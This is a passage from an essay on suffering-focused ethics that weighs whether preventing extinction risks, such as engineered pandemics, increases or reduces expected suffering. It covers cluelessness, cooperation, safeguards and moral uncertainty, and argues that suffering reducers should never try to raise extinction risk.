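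The break-even point depends on whether our neighbours expand, and their existence alone doesn't change it. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers the view that our galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations, none of which will colonise much of it because they lack either the technology or the desire. Most of the space we didn't settle would then stay empty. But if the obstacle is technology, humans probably won't get far either, and the survival side effect would be tiny regardless of who else is out there.

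### What extinction would leave on Earth

A replacement might also evolve on Earth, which Riché points out should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. On the "hard-steps" view, human-like intelligence should be extremely rare because it required several evolutionary steps that were each very unlikely in the time available. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there were no such steps. On their account, humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface became habitable for the necessary forms of life only in stages.

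If Mills and colleagues are right, a second intelligent species would have a fairly good chance of evolving, since the environment that suited us would still be there. Even on the hard-steps view, evolution wouldn't have to start again from bacteria. A virus that killed only humans would leave apes and crows, whose ancestors already passed most of the steps, though mirror bacteria might leave much less alive.

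Suppose a successor species has a 20% chance of expanding, would cause as much suffering as we would, and has no alien rivals. The break-even point in the example then falls from 0.11% to about 0.09%. The real drop would be slightly smaller, because a species that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve could reach fewer galaxies than we could.

Wild animals would go on suffering in the meantime. DiGiovanni counts this among the strongest suffering-focused reasons to prevent extinction, since people could in principle use biotechnology to improve animals' lives. But many environmentalists and vegans object to intervening in nature. People might also spread wildlife. DiGiovanni supposes only a one-in-a-million chance that they put it on a million Earth-sized planets, or simulate as much, and concludes that survival is still worse for wild animals in expectation. Those numbers amount to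 one extra Earth of wild animals in expectation, and people would have to end all wild-animal suffering on Earth to offset it.

The wider universe may already contain suffering that humans could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected value here comes from possibilities that nobody has thought of, but they give two examples. We might come to care about fundamental physical processes, which are everywhere, or we might find a way to trade with agents in distant parts of the universe. Their rough calculation assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims that we would share after reflection as on aims opposed to ours. On that assumption, humanity may well relieve more suffering than it causes.

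DiGiovanni accepts every other number in the calculation but puts the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result. Beings that spread through space will probably want more life for its own sake, so they might try to help an alien species by increasing its numbers. On DiGiovanni's view, cosmic rescue still counts in favour of survival, but not by enough to outweigh the considerations against it. Nobody has the data to determine whether the ratio is 10 or 40.

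### Whether anyone can estimate effects this small

An astrobiologist who read Riché's argument thought it far too speculative to guide how millions of dollars are spent. Another reader agreed that guesses about aliens are arbitrary, but replied that this doesn't justify treating the aliens' effect as zero. We may be unable to say whether preventing extinction is good or bad for sentient beings overall.

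This is the *cluelessness* that St Jules felt about AI safety work. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that it first appeared as a problem for consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong, but may also threaten other ethical theories. Some cluelessness is harmless. Driving to work may change who meets whom, and so who is alive a century from now, but you have no reason to expect a worse result than if you had stayed at home. Greaves contrasts this with *complex cluelessness*, in which we have some reasons to think an act's unforeseeable effects will be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

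The table shows how preventing one catastrophic engineered pandemic changes expected suffering, as a percentage of the suffering in a future without the pandemic. One row uses the superforecasters' estimate of how often such a pandemic kills everyone, and the other uses the experts' estimate. The columns differ in how much worse a rebuilt civilisation would be and whether equally bad aliens would take 84% of our space.

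| Chance that it kills everyone | No aliens, recovery 5% worse | No aliens, recovery 17% worse | Aliens, recovery 5% worse | Aliens, recovery 17% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (superforecasters) | −4% | −15% | −5% | −17% |
| 33% (experts) | +30% | +22% | +2% | −6% |

Prevention adds suffering in three of the eight cells. If all eight are equally likely, it increases suffering by about 1% on average. Giving the superforecasters 55% of the weight instead of 50% turns that into a slight reduction, and there is no good reason to prefer 50% to 55%. The table also leaves out wild animals and any successor species.

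Better forecasting probably won't settle the matter. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) reviews the record of long-range predictions. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Superforecasters' errors were roughly twice as large a year before an event as just before it. The paper extends that trend to argue that superforecasters would do no better than chance within a century, which goes well beyond the data. It also argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, good and bad futures are equally likely and their expected value is zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives it saves now, and some global health charities would do more good for the same money.

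That symmetry doesn't apply to suffering, because suffering can't fall below zero. Someone who knows nothing about the far future should still expect more suffering if civilisation expands than if space stays empty. But they can't tell whether a project would make the expanded civilisation any better, so they have no reason to think that anything outweighs the side effect.

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell thinks people mistake difficulty for cluelessness. A hard question may have a reasonable answer that nobody has found yet. Cluelessness is the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated. Chappell proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects too, and he finds it absurd to regard a nuclear war as equally likely to turn out well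 or badly.

A critic responded by imagining an "Anti-Richard", whose best guess is that starting a nuclear war would be good because the survivors might be more peaceful or kinder aliens might replace us, and asked why we should trust one Richard over the other. Chappell answered that a sceptic can raise this sort of doubt about any philosophical question, and that all anyone can do is examine the claims and decide which are most credible. The critic replied that this disagreement is largely about facts. On the critic's account, evolution has given people sound judgement about jumping off cliffs, since those with poor judgement died, but no similar process has trained anyone's judgement about the cosmic effects of war.

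Chappell is right that the mere existence of an Anti-Richard proves little, but his principle can't help much with survival side effects. The visible good in these cases is that people survive, and suffering reducers doubt that survival is good in the long run.

### Acting without an answer

Byrnes and St Jules, in their exchange about AI safety, considered giving less weight to long chains of cause and effect. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, a chain of two links holds 64% of the time and a chain of five only 33%. For pandemic prevention, this discount shrinks the benefit more than the side effect. The side effect occurs if people survive, expand, and create some beings who suffer. The benefit depends on a longer chain, in which the pandemic would have to destabilise politics, the instability would have to start an AI race, and the race would have to produce careless AI that caused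 extra suffering. A suffering reducer who discounts long chains should therefore become less keen on preventing pandemics.

We can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, discusses the *maximality rule*, on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability assignment in the range. In the table above, preventing a pandemic changes expected suffering by between −17% and +30%, so the rule permits either funding prevention or not funding it. Mogensen finds the rule plausible and argues that it is in tension with many of the priority rankings effective altruists have proposed.

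However, the rule rarely determines which option to choose. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis (2023) objects that ranges leave options incomparable and tend to produce excessive scepticism. Even if a better design lowered every figure in the table by one percentage point, the range would run from −18% to +29%, and the rule would still permit either choice. DiGiovanni accepts the sceptical result, arguing that we understand the possible consequences of our actions too coarsely for impartial concern to justify any act over any other.

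DiGiovanni took a less drastic position in an earlier reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, treating our uncertainty as a reason to improve the lives of future beings rather than to change the probability of extinction in either direction. This favours targeted work, such as research on surrogate goals. Someone who funds that research doesn't need to know how often pandemics kill everyone or whether aliens would take our place, because the research hardly changes who settles space. They still need to know whether it makes AI systems demand more from each other or takes researchers away from something better, but these questions concern the next few decades, and researchers can partly answer them with experiments.

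In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Vinding (2022) looks to rules of thumb. He observes that good chess strategies exist even though nobody can foresee how a game will go, and thinks something similar holds for reducing suffering. But chess players learned their strategies from an enormous number of finished games, and no one has seen how even one settled galaxy turns out.

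In a later essay, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding assumes for the sake of argument that we are completely clueless about the long run. He imagines someone with 95% credence in a view on which all consequences matter and 5% in a view on which only those we can realistically assess matter. If the broader view offers no basis for choosing, the person can choose using the narrower one, however little credence it has. In one of his illustrations, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years. Expansion would barely have begun by then, so on that view preventing a pandemic is plainly good.

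DiGiovanni objected in the comments that different cut-offs can give opposite verdicts. A donation to the Humane Slaughter Association reduces farmed animals' suffering soon, but it might later increase wild-animal suffering by making meat more expensive. Choosing a cut-off may then be as arbitrary as choosing a probability. Vinding answered that his approach doesn't depend on discounting the future at any particular rate, but DiGiovanni's objection applies to any limit on which consequences count. If the cut-off were ten million years instead of 700, the calculation would again include most of the suffering that settlers of the galaxy might cause.

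Vinding also appeals to virtue, which needs no cut-off. A general whose soldiers are torturing people should stop them, and waiting for an estimate of the effects over the next billion years would be callous. A compassionate person would try to stop a pandemic for the same reason. Vinding thinks virtue can favour effectiveness too, since saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive is more compassionate than saving ten. But a compassionate person choosing between pandemic prevention and surrogate goals has no such numbers to compare.

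## Whether suffering-focused agents should still support the work

Suppose someone could calculate that a pandemic project adds slightly more suffering than it removes. A donor who cares only about suffering could decline to fund it, support it as a favour to people who want humanity to survive, ask those people for something in return for support, or try to change the project.

In the earlier example, expected happiness is 50 units and expected suffering is 5. A project that makes expansion 2% more likely and cuts conditional suffering by 1% raises expected suffering to 5.049 units, so a suffering-focused agent counts it as a loss, while a classical utilitarian counts it as a net gain of 0.951. No real project is this large, but neither judgment would change if all the effects were a thousand times smaller.

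### Declining to help

Declining to support the project is easy and breaks no promise, but it achieves very little. If the project has an 80% chance of going ahead without the donor and a 90% chance with the donor, refusing reduces expected suffering by a tenth of 0.049 units, or about a thousandth of the total.

A better reason to decline is that the money could do more elsewhere. If donating the same amount to research on surrogate goals would cut conditional suffering by 0.1%, it would prevent about as much suffering as the refusal does. This reason also applies to projects that reduce suffering slightly, and it gives nobody reason to take offence, since every donor turns down most projects.

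### Helping as a favour

In *Why altruists should be cooperative*, Vinding (2020) uses "cooperative" to mean both ordinary decency and a willingness to compromise with people who hold different values. He thinks cooperating makes others more willing to join suffering reducers, and that more cooperation in general would weaken some of the main causes of s-risks.

Tomasik resisted this idea until the researcher Carl Shulman persuaded him. Tomasik's argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly. The successful programs never acted selfishly first, but they retaliated when others did. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers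 should offer help first and withdraw it for a while if others give nothing back.

In the example, the donor's support for the project adds about 0.005 units of suffering and gives the classical utilitarian about 0.095 units of value. The donor comes out ahead if the utilitarian responds with work that cuts expected suffering by more than a thousandth. However, Axelrod's programs had a record of each other's last move, whereas a charity that receives a cheque may never learn that the donor disagrees with its aims. Unless the donor explains this, the charity has no reason to return the favour.

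Altruists who don't cooperate fund only the projects that best fit their own values. Some effective altruists compare the result to the underfunding of public goods in economics, because too little money goes to projects that people with many different moral views support, and too much goes to projects that people with other moral views consider harmful. The same money could almost always be divided in a way that everyone would prefer.

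### How widely people support each kind of work

If suffering-focused agents support the work as a favour to others, the value of that favour depends partly on how many people want it. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether, at the margin, work to reduce the chance of "our" extinction is better than work to improve the futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "our" to cover all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. Extinction in this sense comes much closer to an end of expansion than human extinction does, and the definition counts most AI safety work as improving the future. It confused people, and at least one participant deliberately ignored it when voting.

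Tremlett leaned towards preventing extinction because most moral frameworks recommend it, and he knew of no other way to shape the future that had such wide support. He also worried that visions of the future that seem unobjectionable now may look bad in a century. Kenneth Diao thought this argument was self-defeating, because if people's ideals are that unreliable, the future may be bad and not worth saving.

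A commenter called OscarD made a similar point about breadth in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), and MacAskill agreed. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per statistical life, so avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk to everyone is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $1 trillion for the whole country. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he takes it as a sign of latent demand for reducing such risks, whereas he sees almost no public interest in how people will use resources outside the Solar System. Tremlett objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for far smaller decisions.

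Other participants doubted that improving the future is cooperative at all. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that if utilitarians win an extra 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, called attempts to change the long-term trajectory "longterm power grabs", though he admitted that this was cynical and oversimplified.

That criticism applies much more to campaigns to fill space with a favoured kind of mind than to safeguards against torture. St Jules doubts that people will ever agree on population ethics, but expects them to converge on preventing unnecessary suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice. Support also depends on the specific proposal. David Moss suggested that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risks from AI, but added that his group hadn't found evidence of this in its initial research.

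These are mostly the impressions of effective altruists rather than measurements of public opinion. If they are right that preventing extinction is popular, suffering reducers would please many people by supporting the work, but they would have little to bargain with, because a popular project will probably go ahead without their support.

### Spacefaring in exchange for safeguards

Tomasik proposes a compromise in which suffering reducers let others try to settle space, and those others take more care to prevent suffering there. He thinks resistance has a very small chance of complete success, while a compromise has a much better chance of achieving part of what suffering reducers want. If resistance had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering and a compromise had a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it, the compromise would prevent five times as much suffering in expectation. It would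 also help in the roughly 30% of cases where Tomasik thinks expansion would reduce suffering overall and stopping it would therefore be a mistake.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a smaller example. A company trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners demand a ban. The legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses it values most, and much of the suffering stops.

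The same kind of bargain works in the numerical example. Suppose the project's supporters add a safeguard that raises the cut in conditional suffering from 1% to 2%, just above the break-even point of 1.96%. Expected suffering then falls from 5 units to 4.998. The reduction in suffering also raises the project's value to the classical utilitarian from 0.951 to 1.002.

A classical utilitarian would want the safeguard anyway if it cost nothing, so a bargain is necessary only when it costs something. The last row of the table assumes that the safeguard takes a tenth of the budget and that the project therefore makes expansion only 1.8% more likely.

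| What the suffering reducer does | Chance the project goes ahead | Change in expected suffering | Gain for a classical utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 80% | +0.039 | +0.761 |
| Supports the project as it stands | 90% | +0.044 | +0.856 |
| Supports it with a free safeguard | 90% | −0.002 | +0.902 |
| Supports it with the costly safeguard | 90% | −0.011 | +0.821 |

Both sides prefer the costly safeguard to a refusal. But the utilitarian would rather have unconditional support, and has no reason to adopt the safeguard if the donor will help regardless. Offering unconditional help therefore weakens the donor's ability to bargain for the safeguard, at least within a single project.

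### Why such bargains may fail

The promised restraint would be hard to enforce, because the project makes survival more likely now, while the restraint might have to bind settlers who live centuries later and never agreed to it. Future institutions for compromise could help, but suffering reducers can't count on them. They would do better to ask for safeguards that people can put in place during the project.

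Even simple trades between opponents are rare. In 2008 Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control cancel equal amounts of their funding and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik suggests that supporters and opponents of space settlement do the same, but he had not heard of any organisation that arranges such deals. He lists several possible reasons. Each side may overestimate how much it achieves per dollar, and the less effective side won't want to admit that it achieves less by accepting a ratio worse than one to one. Opposing charities may also do work that doesn't cancel out, and some donors may mainly want to show which side they are on.

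Suffering reducers have less bargaining power when they are outnumbered. In the example, the utilitarian accepts the costly safeguard only if the donor's support raises the project's chance of going ahead from 80% to more than 83.4%. If the project were 99% likely to go ahead anyway, the utilitarian would refuse even if the donor's support made it certain. A small movement may also not know when to settle. Tomasik compares it to a startup that could sell now or hold out for a higher price, and warns that waiting can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

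Some people may also refuse to bargain over human survival because they regard it as sacred. Tomasik cites research in which offers of money made people less willing to give up a sacred value, while offers of another sacred value made them more willing. A promise to prevent torture may therefore be better to ask for or offer than money.

Finally, people who prevent a pandemic may not owe suffering reducers anything. They mean to save lives, other people's choices would cause any later suffering, and they see the side effect as a benefit. A general duty to compensate everyone who dislikes an unintended side effect would also encourage people to invent objections. In any case, the potential victims are others, not the suffering reducers themselves. A safeguard against future suffering would at least help those victims, while a payment to a rival movement might not.

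### Offsetting the harm or redesigning the project

Gloor suggests a looser arrangement, in which longtermists who support extinction prevention offset some of the expected harm by also funding targeted work on s-risks, for example in AI safety. He bases this on moral uncertainty and cooperation rather than on a duty to compensate. Many projects that longtermists commonly recommend have little value on downside-focused views or may even be harmful, so a fair portfolio should include something that is clearly good on those views.

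In the example, separate work would have to cut conditional suffering by a further 0.97% to bring expected suffering back to 5 units. Gloor asks only for "some degree" of offsetting. Offsetting's advantage over Tomasik's exchange is that the people running the pandemic project don't have to change anything or trust anyone. But the s-risk work offsets nothing if longtermists would have funded it anyway.

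Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, sets a stricter standard. He argues that people should generally limit measures against extinction to those that also reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe large-scale suffering. Moral improvement might qualify, as might helping war victims in ways that prevent further conflict. Applied to the example, this standard means that a project that doesn't reach the break-even point needs redesigning before it deserves support.

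Knutsson thinks it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without consent, so that another person can enjoy a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. On this view, driving a little less carefully than usual may be right if a passenger needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, but taking the same risk with pedestrians just to make someone's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable. The argument doesn't assume that suffering always outweighs happiness.

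This is a good objection to accepting a risk of vast suffering merely to create more happy people. It is less convincing as an objection to preventing a pandemic, because the people saved are more like the injured passenger. The standard is also hard to apply, since for many projects nobody can tell whether the total risk of suffering goes up or down.

Even so, redesign has a practical advantage, because suffering reducers who help plan a project can add safeguards without negotiating over what happens to the galaxy. One contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that activities with mixed purposes offered more leverage for improving the future than activities that don't affect the chance of survival. If so, a suffering reducer who avoids every project that also makes survival more likely would miss some of the best opportunities to reduce suffering.

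### When the donor is unsure about ethics

So far the donor has been certain that only suffering matters. Suppose instead that the donor is 90% confident in that view and gives classical utilitarianism the other 10%. If a unit means the same on both views, the original project is worth 0.1 × 0.951 − 0.9 × 0.049, or about +0.051. The project would still be worth supporting if the donor gave classical utilitarianism only 5%.

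But that result depends on how the donor compares the two views. If a unit of suffering matters a hundred times as much on the suffering-focused view as on the classical one, the donor needs about 84% credence in classical utilitarianism to reach the same verdict. Philosophers have proposed ways to avoid choosing such a number directly. *Variance voting* rescales moral views so that each has an equal spread of values across the available options. In a *moral parliament*, imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to the donor's credence in it, and they bargain. The suffering-focused delegates might accept a pandemic project that barely matters to them in return for more s-risk research. This resembles Tomasik's exchange, but it is much easier to enforce because one person carries out both sides of the deal.

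Gloor similarly concludes that effective altruists as a group should fund many projects that both kinds of view support, and few that harm one side without giving the other a much greater benefit. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* likewise advises anyone who wants to do well by many moral frameworks to consider a project's effects on both extinction and s-risks.

Some longtermists think uncertainty has a much stronger implication, which is that even a 1% credence in a view that favours a large future might be enough to make survival the top priority. They argue that if humanity survives, our wiser descendants can work out the right ethical view and decide not to settle space if suffering-focused ethics turns out to be correct, whereas extinction would remove that option.

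Gloor thinks this gives far too much weight to keeping options open. A world run by careful, compassionate people who would change course as they learned more has already avoided most of the worst outcomes. The main danger is worlds where such people never get control. Tomasik adds that if people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Keeping options open still has some value, because our descendants might discover a great deal of suffering elsewhere that only they can relieve. But conditional suffering is an average over all the futures with expansion, so a good estimate already includes those where people reflect and then expand more carefully.

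### Why suffering reducers should never raise extinction risk

In the debate thread, John Salter wrote that the far future looked negative on average and that reducing extinction risk would therefore multiply the harm. Greg Colbourn asked why, on that view, Salter wouldn't try to increase the risk. Salter replied that this would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people.

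The plainest reason to support the work is the harm that a catastrophe would do to people. A catastrophe that threatened human survival could kill billions who never consented to the risk, and Knutsson's objections to imposing risks on others fully apply here. Gloor thinks morality includes duties to respect other people's goals as well as concern for their welfare. Someone can therefore give priority to preventing suffering and still regard extinction as unacceptable, because nearly everyone wants to live and wants their family to live.

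Trying to increase extinction risk would also destroy trust in suffering reducers and discredit their cause. Tomasik points out that people sometimes associate critics of technology with the Unabomber, and that violence by a few campaigners has damaged animal advocates' reputation. Most people already want to prevent suffering. If they came to see suffering reducers as dangerous, the movement would lose their goodwill and its chance to influence how people settle space. DiGiovanni therefore considers such attempts counterproductive even for someone who thinks extinction would be good in principle.

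They could also cause a disaster that falls short of extinction. According to the expert forecasts used earlier, most catastrophic nuclear wars and engineered pandemics would leave survivors. A rebuilt civilisation might then settle space under worse conditions.

Suffering-focused agents might also be wrong to oppose expansion. If it would have reduced suffering, extinction would make the mistake impossible to correct. Gloor imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. They discuss it and still disagree. Gloor thinks no good could come of the pessimist then sabotaging the optimist's work, even though they share values.

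These reasons don't all depend on forecasts, and it would be alarming if they did. Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* suggests that people without a commitment to virtue might be more likely to do something extremely harmful. Someone who would kill if they calculated that it was for the best is dangerous, particularly when the calculation depends on guesses about aliens and digital minds.

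People who object to this work can still say so. St Jules told Salter that persuading people not to work on something you consider harmful on balance doesn't seem to break any good rules. But one contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that even discussing such trade-offs in public made effective altruists look out of touch and drove away potential allies.
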